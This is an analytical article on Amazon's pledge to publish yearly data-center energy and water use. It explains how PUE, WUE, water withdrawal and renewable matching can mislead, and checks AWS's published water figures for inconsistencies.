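# Amazon's pledge to publish the yearly energy and water use of its data centers

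## What Amazon announced and the measures needed to judge it

On 2 October 2026 Amazon promised to publish the energy and water use of its data centers every year. Data centers are large buildings full of computers that run cloud services and artificial intelligence (AI). Amazon operates them around the world through its cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, made the promise in *The race our nation can’t afford to lose* (2026), a post on Amazon's website. It included a Data Center Commitment on how Amazon builds and runs its data centers, and introduced Built Together, a fund of more than $1 billion over five years for the American communities that host them.

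The Commitment has four main parts. Amazon says the prices it pays for electricity cover the energy and any grid improvements its data centers need. It no longer uses nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) with government agencies. These contracts bar officials from revealing details of a project. Backup generators at new sites will meet Tier 4, a strict federal emission standard for diesel engines. Each year Amazon will publish its energy use, its water use and the share of its power that comes from carbon-free sources such as wind, solar and nuclear. Inside the Suits, which tracks the promises in *Amazon's data centre commitment* (2026), notes that most of the Commitment describes what Amazon says it already does. The reporting pledge is easier to test than most corporate promises because anyone can check whether the yearly figures appear.

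Built Together is the more expensive announcement. *Amazon's answer to data center backlash* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Amazon will pay the costs that financial aid doesn't cover for certain community college programs, which it expects to open to more than 300,000 students over the five years. Amazon also plans to train up to 100,000 tradespeople a year by the end of 2028, and to pay for energy-efficiency work in more than 30,000 homes and more than 300 schools and community buildings. The $1 billion is in addition to existing commitments, according to *Amazon vows $1 billion for data center towns* (CBS News, 2026). That is about $200 million a year, or about 0.1% of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026, which *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) put at $220 billion, up from $128 billion in 2025. This percentage slightly understates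 the fund's size relative to data center spending, because the $220 billion also pays for robots, semiconductors and satellites.

Amazon had reasons to want goodwill that autumn. Garman counted more than 100 data center moratoriums under consideration, and New York had already imposed one on large new data centers in July. The midterm elections were a month away. According to ABC News' *Amazon to invest $1B into communities amid backlash against data center rollouts* (2026), about six in ten Americans supported limiting the number of new data centers, and a majority were very or extremely concerned about the effect on local electricity prices or water. Garman blamed part of the opposition on foreign governments spreading misinformation. Disinformation researchers think such claims overstate the foreign role in a grassroots movement, according to Taipei Times' *Amazon makes vow to data center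 towns* (2026).

On 30 September the Senate fell three votes short of the 60 needed to take up the Ratepayer Protection Act, voting 57 to 43. The bill, which the House had passed by 417 to 3, would have utilities recover from large data centers the full cost of the grid upgrades those centers need. The first part of Amazon's Commitment resembles this requirement that Congress had just failed to enact, and Amazon had signed a similar White House pledge in March. Angelo (2026) reported in *‘Hold us accountable’ on data centers, Amazon sustainability chief says* that Kara Hurst, Amazon's chief sustainability officer, had said ten days before Garman's post that the company would seek to be more transparent about the environmental impact of its data centers.

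### An invented data center

A yearly report's usefulness depends on which quantities it includes. "Water use" and "clean energy" can each refer to several different measures, and the same building can appear to use little water by one measure and a lot by another. A hypothetical data center with round numbers shows how these measures relate.

Suppose that its computers use 100 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity in a year, a steady draw of a little over 11 megawatts. This is the IT load. Fans, pumps, lighting and losses in the power equipment take another 20 million kWh, so the site as a whole uses 120 million. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total divided by the IT load:

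PUE = 120 million kWh ÷ 100 million kWh = 1.2

A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Amazon's *Sustainability Report 2025 AWS Summary* gives a worldwide PUE of 1.14 for 2025, compared with an average of 1.25 for the public cloud industry. The ratio measures only overhead. If the operator installed better chips that did the same work with 80 million kWh, and the overhead stayed at 20 million, the site would use a sixth less electricity but its PUE would worsen to 1.25.

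Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. For most of the year, our data center does this by blowing outside air past the servers. On hot days, the air first passes through wet pads, where some of the water evaporates and cools it. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so the operator drains some of it to the sewer and adds fresh water. This is called direct evaporative cooling, and AWS uses it where the weather permits.

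If the site takes 20 million liters from the town's supply over the year, its water withdrawal is 20 million liters. If it sends 5 million liters back through the sewer and the other 15 million evaporate, its water consumption is 15 million liters. A town needs both numbers because its pipes and treatment works have to deliver the full 20 million, while the local river or aquifer loses 15 million if the drained water returns to the same basin.

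Water usage effectiveness (WUE) relates the water to the computing. Amazon counts withdrawal:

WUE = 20 million liters ÷ 100 million kWh = 0.20 liters per kWh

A company that counted consumption would get 0.15 for the same plant, and would look a quarter more efficient without saving any water. Amazon uses the stricter measure, and its worldwide figure for 2025 was 0.12. Anyone who knows the water withdrawn and the WUE can divide the first by the second to estimate the IT load, as long as both figures cover the same buildings.

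None of this includes the water used at power plants. Many coal, gas and nuclear plants evaporate water to cool their steam, while wind turbines and solar panels need very little. If the plants on our data center's grid evaporate one liter for each kWh they supply (an invented figure, and real grids vary a lot), the site's indirect water use is 120 million liters, eight times what the site itself evaporates. Amazon's WUE excludes this indirect use, as does its goal of being "water positive" by 2030, which means returning more water to communities than its data centers use directly.

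Indirect use matters because an operator can cut water use on site by using more electricity, which itself takes water to generate. If the town objects and the operator replaces the wet pads with electric chillers, the town keeps its 15 million liters, and withdrawal for cooling and WUE both fall to zero. But the chillers need, say, another 10 million kWh, which raises PUE to 1.3 and evaporates another 10 million liters from a river that supplies the power plants elsewhere. That may well be worthwhile if the town is short of water and the river is not. Amazon defends evaporative cooling with the same tradeoff, arguing that a little water saves electricity, especially at the height of summer, when the grid is under the greatest strain.

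### Ratios, totals and the hottest day

PUE and WUE are both ratios, so they can improve while total energy and water use rise. For example, the invented data center could triple its IT load over five years while installing better equipment throughout.

| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| IT load (million kWh) | 100 | 300 |
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Total electricity (million kWh) | 120 | 330 |
| WUE (liters withdrawn per kWh) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
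| Water withdrawal (million liters) | 20 | 30 |
| Indirect water use (million liters) | 120 | 330 |

The operator could truthfully announce that it had halved its WUE, even though the town would be supplying 50% more water and the grid 175% more electricity. The total falls only if the ratio shrinks faster than the computing grows. AWS added more than 1.2 gigawatts of data center capacity in the last quarter of 2025 alone, enough for nearly 90 sites like the one in year 1.

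Amazon has since set a goal with this property. Hurst (2026), in *Amazon sets goal to cut electricity carbon intensity 65% by 2030*, announced a target for emissions per megawatt-hour of electricity the company uses, measured against 2019. A 65% cut leaves 35% of the 2019 rate, so if Amazon's electricity use in 2030 is more than about 2.9 times what it was in 2019 (1 ÷ 0.35), it can hit the target and still have higher emissions from electricity than in 2019. Hurst is open about this, and presents intensity as a way to see whether the power supply is getting cleaner "however much we grow". That is reasonable to want to know, but readers also need total emissions to know how much carbon goes into the air.

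Ratios are still useful, because a total alone would make any growing company look wasteful and would make a company look better if it simply moved its computing into another company's less efficient building. A reader who has both the ratio and the total for the same sites can tell growth from waste.

Even a yearly total can mislead, because it doesn't show how much water a site uses on its peak days. Spread over 365 days, our data center's 20 million liters in year 1 come to about 55,000 liters (14,500 gallons) a day. That is close to the average for Amazon's data centers in Garman's post, less than 13,000 gallons a day, or as much as 42 US households use. But AWS needs water for evaporative cooling during less than 10% of the year. If our site draws all its water on 40 hot days, it uses an average of 500,000 liters (132,000 gallons) on each of them, about nine times the yearly average,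 and more on the hottest. Lawns and households are also likely to use the most water on those days. A water utility has to build pumps and pipes for the day of highest demand, so even an accurate yearly average is of little use to its engineers.

Averages across sites also hide differences. AWS uses no cooling water in some of its most water-stressed regions, including the Middle East, South Africa and India. If one data center uses no water and another uses 26,000 gallons a day, the average is 13,000, and neither host town can tell from the average how much its own data center uses. Each town needs a site-level figure, meaning one for a single data center or campus.

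### Whose building, and whose electricity

A company's total also depends on which buildings it counts. Amazon owns some data centers, leases others, and shares some buildings with other tenants. Suppose our data center belongs to a landlord, Amazon's servers make up a quarter of the IT load, and one water meter serves the whole building. Amazon could report a quarter of the water, 5 million liters, based on its share of the power. It could also leave the building out, on the grounds that the landlord runs the cooling. Either method is defensible, but a company that switched methods between reports would show a change in water use that never happened.

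The AWS summary for 2025 reports that AWS's leased, owned and shared data centers withdrew 9.4 billion liters of water. It also reports that 22% of withdrawals took place in regions of high or extremely high water stress, but that percentage covers only leased and owned data centers. Because the total includes shared data centers and the percentage does not, the two can't be multiplied to calculate how much water AWS withdrew from those regions.

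With electricity, the harder problem is deciding what counts as clean. Suppose the operator of our data center signs a contract with a solar farm that generates 120 million kWh a year, exactly what the site uses. Under renewable matching, which compares a year's consumption with the renewable generation bought for that year, the site is now 100% renewable. But the servers run day and night. For simplicity, assume the solar farm generates power at a constant rate for twelve hours a day and none for the other twelve. During the day it generates twice what the data center needs, and the surplus goes to other customers. At night the data center runs on whatever the local grid supplies. Matched hour by hour, the solar farm covers only half of the site's use. The farm might also be on a different grid, so that its power never reaches the site, and yearly matching would still give 100%.

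Amazon reports that it matched 100% of the electricity its whole business used in 2025 with renewable sources, for the third year running. Hurst argues for buying such power because each new project can displace fossil-fuel generation on the grid. The argument has force, since the daytime surplus in the example means that a gas plant somewhere burns less. An older *unsustainability report* by critics estimated that, when Amazon was claiming 90% renewable energy, the power from local utilities in its US data center regions was only 22% renewable. Amazon's percentage includes the projects it pays for, while the critics' percentage describes the mix that its neighbors on the same grid receive.

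Amazon could use either approach, or combine them, to calculate the carbon-free share it has promised to publish. That share will also count nuclear power, which renewable matching does not. In the solar contract example, suppose the farm is on the data center's own grid, and nuclear plants and wind supply 40% of that grid's power at night. An hourly count that includes the grid's clean power then gives 70%, because the solar farm covers half of the data center's use and the grid's clean power covers 40% of the rest. An hourly count of only the power the company has contracted for gives 50%, and yearly matching gives 100%.

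## Reading the pledge: what the yearly report must contain

Capelouto (2026), in *Amazon launches new data center commitments*, says Amazon vowed to publish its data centers' energy and water use annually. A summary on the website ISOC Live lists five items: energy use, energy efficiency, water use, water efficiency, and the percentage of energy from carbon-free sources. The two efficiency measures make little difference in practice, since Amazon publishes them anyway.

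Anyone who wants to hold Amazon to its exact words should keep a dated copy of them, because the company can edit its website. Besides Garman's post, they can check the standing page called Data Center Commitments, which is linked in the menu above Hurst's November post.

### How much of it is new

The pledged report could add the most new information on energy use. The climate and energy pages of Amazon's AWS summary for 2025 give the power usage effectiveness (PUE), the capacity added in the last quarter and the output of Amazon's carbon-free projects, but not the total electricity its data centers used. *Amazon reveals it used more energy than New Zealand in 2025* (Hale, 2026) compares the country's energy use with that of Amazon, which also runs warehouses and a delivery fleet. Yearly totals for the data centers alone would show how fast their energy demand is growing.

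Amazon could keep its promise on energy efficiency by carrying on as before. AWS already publishes its PUE worldwide and by region, and the worldwide figure for 2025 was only slightly better than the 1.15 of 2024. Amazon also has figures on the computing itself, which PUE doesn't measure. It claims that Trainium3, its chip for training AI models, produces more than five times as many tokens (the small pieces of text a model generates) per megawatt as the previous chip. A yearly figure for computing per kilowatt-hour across all its data centers would be new, but the pledge doesn't require one.

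Amazon's first worldwide total for water use was for 2025. According to Latitude Media's *Amazon finally reports its annual water use at data centers*, the company said that withdrawals had fallen since 2024 even as it added capacity, but it published no historical tables, so readers can't compare totals until the next one is published. They can already compare water efficiency, because the AWS summary gives the WUE for each year since 2021, when it was 0.25 liters per kWh, about twice the 2025 figure.

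Amazon had also said in its July AWS summary that it would in future report the "percentage of carbon-free energy used to power our operations". The October pledge made this reporting yearly. If Amazon keeps matching energy over the whole year, as it does for renewables, the share will be 100% again. A figure below 100% would be more informative, because it would probably mean Amazon had adopted a stricter rule, such as hourly matching.

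Amazon had already published or promised nearly everything on the list except, apparently, an electricity total for its data centers. In October, it mainly added a promise to keep reporting the other items.

### What the words leave open

The pledge requires Amazon to publish the figures every year. Because the five-item list separates use from efficiency, Amazon must report totals as well as ratios. Most other details depend on how generously Amazon interprets its own words. In the table below, the narrow reading is roughly the least Amazon could publish and still plausibly claim to have kept its promise.

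| Open question | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Which operations? | One energy total for all of Amazon, which shows the company's growth but hides the data centers' part in it | A separate total for data centers, which shows what cloud computing and AI use |
| Which places? | One world total, which shows only the overall trend | Figures by country, state and site, which show a town its own data center's use |
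| Whose buildings? | Only data centers Amazon owns, so the total can fall when Amazon leases more | Owned, leased and shared data centers, listed separately, which shows the whole footprint and any shift between them |
| Which energy? | Purchased electricity, which shows demand on the grid | Fuel burned on site as well, which also shows the use of generators and gas turbines |
| Which water? | Either withdrawal or consumption, which shows the load on the pipes or the loss to the river | Both, split by source, which shows each of these and how much is drinking water |
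| Peak demand? | Yearly totals only, which show average use | The highest day's water and highest hour's power, which show what utilities must build for |
| Indirect water? | Left out, so readers see only what the sites take in | An estimate for the power plants, which shows whether saving water on site moves the burden elsewhere |
| Starting when? | Figures for 2027, published in 2028, which leave a gap after 2025 | Figures for 2026, published in 2027 with earlier years alongside, which show a trend at once |
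| Who checks? | Nobody outside Amazon, so readers have to trust its figures | An outside reviewer, whose statement shows which figures it examined and how closely |
| What if Amazon stops? | The report simply fails to appear, and readers have to guess why | Amazon gives notice and reasons, which shows whether it changed its policy or had a problem with the data |

Amazon's published water total covers its data centers, while its renewable matching and new carbon intensity goal cover the whole company. If the first report follows the same pattern, the water total will cover only data centers and the energy total will cover everything Amazon runs. Readers could not then divide one by the other to check the WUE.

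It's harder to guess how far Amazon will break the figures down by location. Capelouto described the October commitments as an attempt to win support for data centers in the US, but the AWS summary gives only worldwide totals, so even a US total would add information. Amazon has already published figures for at least one state. AWS's *California Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) includes yearly PUE and WUE for data centers that AWS operates, a description that may leave out buildings where a landlord runs the cooling. AWS (2026) also put its 2025 water withdrawals in California at about 154 million liters, or 1.6% of its worldwide total. If Amazon had only one data center in a state, a figure for the state would also be the figure for that site.

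Amazon probably has much of the data for site-level reporting. It expanded smart metering across its data centers in 2025 to monitor water use in real time, so it should know how much water many of them use on a hot day. One commercial argument for keeping some of this data private is that competitors could roughly estimate a site's computing capacity from its electricity use. The argument is weaker for peak-day water use, which depends heavily on the weather and the cooling design and so reveals much less about capacity.

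Garman's post doesn't make clear what "water use" means. In one paragraph, he compares data centers' "water consumption" with total industrial "water use" and then cites a ranking of industries by "water withdrawals". Withdrawal is the most likely meaning in the yearly report, because Amazon bases both its WUE and its published total on withdrawals.

The reported trend could also depend on which sources of water Amazon counts. In 2025, 26 of its data centers used reclaimed water (treated wastewater) for cooling, which saved 849 million liters of drinking water. Amazon has contracts to supply 130 data centers this way, and expects its reclaimed water commitments to save 6 billion liters of fresh water a year. This benefits the towns involved, but if Amazon switched to reporting only drinking water, its total could fall while its data centers took in more water.

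Inside the Suits expects the first figures by October 2027, which is its own estimate, counted as one year from the announcement. Amazon had published its 2025 figures by early July 2026. On the same schedule, the 2026 figures would appear around July 2027, and readers would have good reason to ask why if nothing had appeared by that October.

### A promise with no penalty

Most of the Commitment describes what Amazon already does, so the company can keep much of it without changing anything. This makes the promises less ambitious but also more believable, since a company that already has the meters and the staff is more likely to produce the numbers. Amazon will also find it more awkward to drop these practices now that they are in writing.

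An example from Indiana shows how a statement like this differs from a binding rule. On 27 October, Amazon published a state-by-state page about its data centers. It said there that it guarantees the utility Indiana Michigan Power payment for at least 80% of its projected demand, whether or not it uses that capacity. Inside the Suits looked up the utility's tariff, the published terms on which it sells power. Under an order that the state's utility commission issued in February 2025, every customer that needs 70 megawatts or more at one plant must pay for at least 80% of its contracted capacity each month. The customer must also sign up for at least 12 years and pay a fee if it later cuts its capacity by more than 20%. Amazon's statement was accurate, and Amazon didn't claim that the guarantee was voluntary, but the tariff would bind the company even without the statement.

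The reporting pledge is a voluntary statement on a company website, with no tariff behind it. Some governments require data centers to report their energy or water use, regardless of what Amazon promises. If Amazon knowingly published false figures, investors or regulators might have a legal claim, but a decision to stop publishing would be much harder to challenge. Stopping would mainly hurt Amazon's reputation, perhaps including among customers who need its data for their own emissions reports. AWS already lets those customers break down the estimated emissions from their own computing by region and service.

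Inside the Suits plans to test most of the other promises against documents that Amazon doesn't write, such as utility filings, county records and air permits. For the yearly figures, it will check only whether they appear. That is enough to decide whether Amazon kept its word, but it does little to show whether the numbers are right, because Amazon will produce them itself. Outside assurance would therefore help, even if it were only limited assurance, in which a reviewer states that it found no sign of material error. A full audit would be stronger.

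### What Amazon has said since September

On 22 September, Hurst invited outsiders to "hold us accountable," in the words of Angelo's headline. To do that, they need a starting figure to measure progress against, but Amazon didn't give one when it announced its carbon intensity goal eight weeks later. Clancy (2026), in *Behind Amazon's new carbon-intensity pledge*, reported that the company hadn't disclosed the 2019 baseline for its 65% cut, although it tracks the measure internally and has published its methodology. Without the baseline and a current figure, nobody outside Amazon can tell how demanding the goal is. If emissions per megawatt-hour have already fallen by 50%, it should be fairly easy to reach, but if they have fallen by 10%, Amazon still has most of the cut to make.

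Amazon publishes another intensity measure, emissions per dollar of revenue. For purchased electricity, this has fallen by 32% since 2019, but it rose by 34% between 2024 and 2025. Chris Roe, Amazon's director of worldwide carbon, prefers a measure tied to the physical thing the company is trying to decarbonize. He has a point, since revenue can change for reasons unrelated to the power supply. Still, replacing the old measure just after a bad year would be a loss. Roe told Clancy that Amazon will report the new measure alongside its other metrics, including total emissions.

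Thomas Day, an analyst at the New Climate Institute, credited Amazon with significant investments in low-carbon technology, but called its pledges for future action very weak and said the company had used its influence to argue for looser emissions accounting rules. If that is right, it's a reason to look closely at the rule Amazon uses to calculate its carbon-free share when it publishes that figure.

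Amazon's promise about NDAs could fill some of the gaps in the yearly report, because a town's water department may hold the site-level figures that Amazon doesn't publish. According to WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026), all three companies have announced plans to end or phase out NDAs with local governments. The Atlanta station had earlier obtained heavily redacted contracts between data center companies and Georgia governments, including one with a water and sewer authority in which even the company's name was blacked out. Amazon says it "no longer" uses NDAs with the government agencies it works with, which leaves unclear whether it has released officials from agreements they had already signed. The promise also doesn't cover electric utilities that are private companies.

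Amazon talked about community again in early December, at AWS's annual re:Invent conference. Moore (2026), in *'We are part of a community'*, reported that the company was looking to give back and make better investments. Roe's comments in November were more relevant to the yearly report. Roe said that Amazon would publish its carbon intensity every year but was still working out how to disclose it. If Amazon is also still deciding how to present the energy and water figures, residents and officials who want them broken down by state or site have time to ask.

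## Checking the water figures

Until June 2026, Amazon published how efficiently its data centers used water, but not how much they used. In an early version of its *Water Positive Methodology*, the rules for its water positive goal, AWS promised to update its worldwide water usage effectiveness (WUE) and a map of its water projects every year, but it didn't promise to publish its total water use.

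| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WUE (liters withdrawn per kWh) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Worldwide withdrawal (billion liters) | not published | not published | not published | not published | 9.4 |

Without totals for the earlier years, outsiders can't tell whether AWS's water use rose or fell. If AWS's computing had doubled over those four years, withdrawals would have stayed about level, and if it had tripled, they would have risen by 44%.

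In October 2025, The Guardian and SourceMaterial, an investigative journalism group, reported on a leaked Amazon memo from 2022. The memo proposed counting only the water that data centers use directly, and not the water used to generate their electricity, because publishing the full amount could harm the company's reputation. Amazon called the memo obsolete and said it misrepresented the company's current strategy. But Amazon's figures do leave out the water used to generate electricity, as do those of most of its rivals.

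On 11 June 2026 Amazon announced its first worldwide total, saying that its data centers had withdrawn about 2.5 billion gallons of water in 2025 (9.4 billion liters in the AWS summary published in July). That is about 5% of what metropolitan Seattle uses in a year, according to Day and Ma (2026) in *Amazon Says Its Data Centers Use 2.5 Billion Gallons of Water*. In Trellis' *Behind Amazon's industry-leading water efficiency score*, Brandon Oyer, who leads AWS's energy and water work in the Americas, explained the decision to publish by saying that communities want more transparency. But Oyer considers efficiency the better measure, and told Latitude Media that totals are "just big numbers". That is a fair view for an engineer comparing two cooling designs, but a water utility needs to know the total because it has to supply that water.

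### What the total covers

The total covers data centers that AWS owns, leases or shares with other companies. The July summary includes "shared" data centers in the 9.4 billion liters, and according to Amazon's *AWS Customer Water Withdrawals Methodology* (2026), AWS collects water reports from outside operators. Quartz therefore appears to have been wrong about the total in June, when it described colocation sites, where Amazon rents space in another company's data center, as missing from Amazon's accounting entirely. These sites supplied about a fifth of Amazon's computing power in 2024. Day and Ma reported, also in June, that the WUE excludes them. The total and the WUE seem to cover different sets of buildings, so dividing one by the other won't give a reliable IT load.

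Under the same methodology, AWS leaves out its offices, Amazon's warehouses and factories, and equipment it installs on customers' premises. It counts only water that supports working data centers, which excludes water used in construction. A town could therefore supply water to a large campus under construction long before Amazon's figures include any of the site's water use.

Amazon also announced that withdrawals had fallen by 2% since 2024, but this figure covers only the sites it owns and operates. Oladimeji (2026) pointed out in *Amazon Data Centers Consumed 2.5 Billion Gallons of Water in 2025* that Amazon gave no figure for its leased sites. Those sites could greatly affect the total, since in 2025 AWS leased roughly as much floor space as the 28.4 million square feet it owned, counting both data centers and offices. If the sites outside the 2% claim accounted for a third of withdrawals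 in 2024, an increase of more than 4% at those sites would have been enough to raise the worldwide total. Amazon could show whether the worldwide total rose or fell by publishing its total for 2024.

Even at the sites it covers, the 2% fall probably combines a large drop in one place with increases in others. Amazon says it cut water use in Northern Virginia, its largest region, by 42%. AWS's *Virginia Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) gives withdrawals of about 996 million liters for the state in 2025. If the 42% applies to all of Virginia, AWS withdrew about 1.7 billion liters there in 2024 and about 720 million fewer in 2025. But a 2% fall at owned and operated sites can't be more than about 190 million liters, because those sites can't have withdrawn more than the worldwide total. So if Amazon owns and operates most of its Virginia sites, its withdrawals at such sites elsewhere must have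 risen by roughly 500 million liters or more. Such a rise isn't improper in a growing business, but a resident of Ohio or Oregon who heard that Amazon's water use was falling could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the local data center was using less.

In its summary, AWS says its efficiency work reduced cooling water use by 938 million liters in 2025. Most of this is probably a saving compared with what AWS would otherwise have used, rather than a drop from 2024, since a drop that large would have been about 9% of the 2024 total.

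AWS's leased and owned data centers made 48% of their water withdrawals in regions of low water stress, where demand is small compared with the renewable supply, and 22% in regions of high or extremely high stress, leaving 30% in between. According to an endnote, AWS based these stress levels on a projection for 2030 by the World Resources Institute, a research organization. A projection makes sense for buildings that will run for decades, but the percentages don't reflect water stress in 2025.

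The most useful local figures are in AWS's state fact sheets, such as the *Oregon Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) and the *Indiana Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026). The WUE figures in the table are for the AWS cloud region in each state, which may not include every site there.

| State | Withdrawn in 2025 (million liters) | Share of worldwide total | WUE in 2024 | WUE in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
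| Virginia | 996 | 10.6% | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Oregon | 914 | 9.7% | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| California | 154 | 1.6% | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Indiana | 92 | 1.0% | not given | not given |

Together, these states account for about 23% of the worldwide total. Virginia and Oregon used similar amounts of water, although Northern Virginia used far less than Oregon per unit of IT energy, as measured by water usage effectiveness (WUE).

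California is a dry state, and its WUE is more than six times Northern Virginia's. AWS says it cools its Northern California data centers with recycled water, which it counts as a withdrawal, so the high WUE doesn't mean that these sites take much drinking water. A state total would be more useful with a breakdown by source, which the sheets don't provide.

### Does the 13,000-gallon average fit?

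Garman's post in October put the average at less than 13,000 gallons a day per data center. The 2.5 billion gallons that Amazon withdrew in 2025 come to about 6.8 million gallons a day:

6.8 million gallons a day ÷ 13,000 gallons a day = about 525 data centers

For the average to be right, Amazon must have divided its total by at least 525 facilities. Bloomberg and SourceMaterial reported in November 2025 that Amazon used more than 900 facilities in over 50 countries, many of them colocation sites. Spread over 900 facilities, the same water comes to about 7,500 gallons a day each. Garman's statement would still be true, but it would be strange to say "less than 13,000" when 7,500 is so much more flattering. Amazon probably left many colocation sites out of its count. If it also left out their water, the count could be somewhat below 525.

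The floor space points to a similar number. AWS owned and leased about 57 million square feet in all, so 525 data centers would average no more than about 108,000 square feet each, which is plausible for a single building but small for a whole campus. Amazon's figure is therefore most likely an average per building, and the water a county has to supply depends on how many buildings it hosts. AWS has contracts to use reclaimed water at 38 data centers on five campuses in Spotsylvania County, Virginia. At 13,000 gallons a day each, they would need about 494,000 gallons a day, or as much as 1,600 households by Garman's comparison. Using reclaimed water at all 38 should greatly reduce the burden on the drinking water supply, but the county will still have to treat and deliver the reclaimed water.

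Climate and cooling design also affect water use. The invented data center, with an IT load of 100 million kWh a year, would withdraw about 28,000 gallons a day at Northern California's WUE and about 4,300 at Northern Virginia's. According to Day and Ma, Amazon's data centers around Phoenix need no outside water for cooling, because their chillers circulate water and refrigerant in closed loops.

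Data centers' water use can vary greatly by season. AWS's withdrawals in Indiana average about 66,000 gallons a day over the year, but AWS says its data centers in St. Joseph County use no cooling water from October to March. If that pattern held across the state and cooling accounted for nearly all the water, AWS's Indiana sites would have withdrawn about 130,000 gallons on an average day from April to September.

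### Is Amazon already water positive?

The water figures in the AWS summary appear to conflict. AWS's data centers withdrew 9.4 billion liters in 2025, and water projects returned the same amount to communities. Those amounts would suggest 100%, but Amazon says it is only 75% of the way to being water positive.

Amazon's *Water Positive Methodology* (2026) sets out the calculation:

Water positive % = (reused water + water from replenishment) ÷ (total withdrawal − water from sustainable sources) × 100

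Reused water is water that a data center passes directly to another user, such as spent cooling water that a farm uses for irrigation. Replenishment is the water returned by projects that Amazon funds. Sustainable sources are recycled water and rain collected on site. Amazon subtracts these because they don't draw on the local freshwater supply.

The formula makes the figures harder to explain. Reclaimed water saved AWS 849 million liters of drinking water in 2025. If AWS withdrew about that much reclaimed water, the formula's denominator is at most about 8.55 billion liters. The numerator is at least 9.4 billion liters, plus whatever Amazon counts as reused. The result would then be at least 110%, meaning Amazon had already met the worldwide part of its goal, five years early.

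The figure of 9.4 billion liters returned appears to be about 3 billion too high, because it doesn't fit either of two published statements. In its June announcement, Amazon said it returned 3 gallons of water for every 4 used, and Latitude Media reported that the company had returned two-thirds of what it withdrew. Both statements fit the formula if Amazon credited 6.4 billion liters to its data centers, which is 68% of 9.4 billion, or about two-thirds, and 75% of 8.55 billion.

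One likely explanation is that the 9.4 billion liters include projects that Amazon doesn't count toward the data center goal. Amazon has a separate goal for all its operations in India, including warehouses and offices, and its *Water stewardship* page reports that it returned 120% of the water it used there in 2025. To account for the whole gap, though, Amazon's Indian sites would need to have used about 2.5 billion liters, more than a quarter of what AWS's data centers withdrew worldwide. The 9.4 billion could also be the amount that the projects running at the end of 2025 can return in a full year. Some of them would have started partway through the year and returned less. Amazon's published methodology doesn't show whether either explanation is correct. Until Amazon publishes each number in the formula, readers should use the 75% and shouldn't compare the two 9.4 billion figures.

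The figures also depend on what Amazon counts as returned water. In Oregon, AWS pays to lease water rights, which keeps more water in Birch Creek. It credits the project with about 325 million gallons a year, more than the 242 million it withdrew in the whole state in 2025. In Virginia, AWS expects 500 million gallons a year, nearly twice its withdrawals there, from a program that pays dairy farms to reduce nutrient runoff. For projects like this, Amazon counts the volume of water that becomes less polluted. Cleaner rivers are worth paying for, and the Potomac and Chesapeake Bay should benefit, but the program won't give Virginia water utilities more water on a hot day. It makes up about four-fifths of what AWS plans to replenish in the state.

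Amazon has also relaxed the local part of its goal. Besides the worldwide target, it aims to be water positive in each water-scarce river basin where it uses more than a minimum amount. The earlier version of the methodology focused on basins where AWS used more than 100,000 gallons a year, about as much as one American household. The March 2026 version raised this minimum to 25 million gallons, about what 230 households use. At Garman's average, AWS could run five data centers in a dry basin and still stay below the minimum. Some dry communities that the old rule covered may have lost the promise of local replenishment, though there is a reasonable case for spending the money where AWS uses the most water.

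### The Georgia fact sheet

In the AWS summary, a worldwide WUE of 0.12 is an improvement of 20% since 2024 and 52% since 2021. AWS's *Georgia Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the same 0.12 but calls it an improvement of 33% since 2024 and 60% since 2021. The summary's percentages are the right ones for a WUE of 0.12:

- From 0.15 to 0.12 is a fall of 20%, and from 0.25 to 0.12 is a fall of 52%.
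- From 0.15 to 0.10 is a fall of 33%, and from 0.25 to 0.10 is a fall of 60%.

Rounding can't explain the difference. Even if the true figures were as far apart as rounding allows, about 0.155 in 2024 and 0.115 in 2025, the improvement would be only 26%. The Georgia sheet seems to pair the final figure with percentages calculated for a WUE of 0.10, perhaps from an early estimate.

A preview copy of Amazon's website contains what appears to be a later version of the sheet. In it, AWS removed both percentages without explaining why. AWS also replaced the Georgia figures for PUE and WUE, which described how it had designed the sites to perform, with North American averages from actual operation. Using operating data is an improvement, but the sheet no longer includes any efficiency figure for Georgia.

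In both versions, AWS reports that it withdrew 875 liters of water in Atlanta in 2025, less than a typical American household uses in a day. That is strangely low even if AWS's Georgia campuses had barely started operating or "Atlanta" means one small site, because 875 liters would barely cover drinking water and toilets for a few employees for a month. AWS may have confused the units, since it reports customers' water use in cubic meters, and 875 cubic meters would be 875,000 liters. In the later version, AWS kept the figure and added a conversion to 231 gallons.

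These mistakes suggest that nobody checked the state sheets as carefully as the worldwide total. They cast little doubt on that total, which comes from a different document and has had some outside review. A resident or reporter who wants to quote a state sheet should first compare it with the AWS summary and ask AWS about any number that looks too good.

### What to check in next year's total

A higher water total for 2026 wouldn't be a bad sign in itself. AWS is adding capacity quickly, and it switches on evaporative cooling when the outside air is above about 85°F, so a hot summer alone can raise its water use. The first thing to check is whether the new total covers the same water as the old one.

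The outside review of the 2025 data left out domestic water, such as water for toilets and sinks, at sites that other companies run for AWS. Amazon estimates this at less than 3% of AWS's water use and will include it from 2026. If the 9.4 billion liters also left it out, adding it could raise the total by up to about 290 million liters, more than the 2% fall that Amazon announced in June. If Amazon instead narrowed what it counts, for example by dropping shared sites or reclaimed water, the total would look better than it should.

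When the coverage changes, Amazon should recalculate the earlier years on the new basis. It has promised to do this for the water data it gives customers whenever it makes a significant change in method. It might revise the 2025 total from 9.4 billion to, say, 9.6 billion liters, with a note explaining why. The trend will be misleading if the 2025 total stays the same while the 2026 total has wider coverage.

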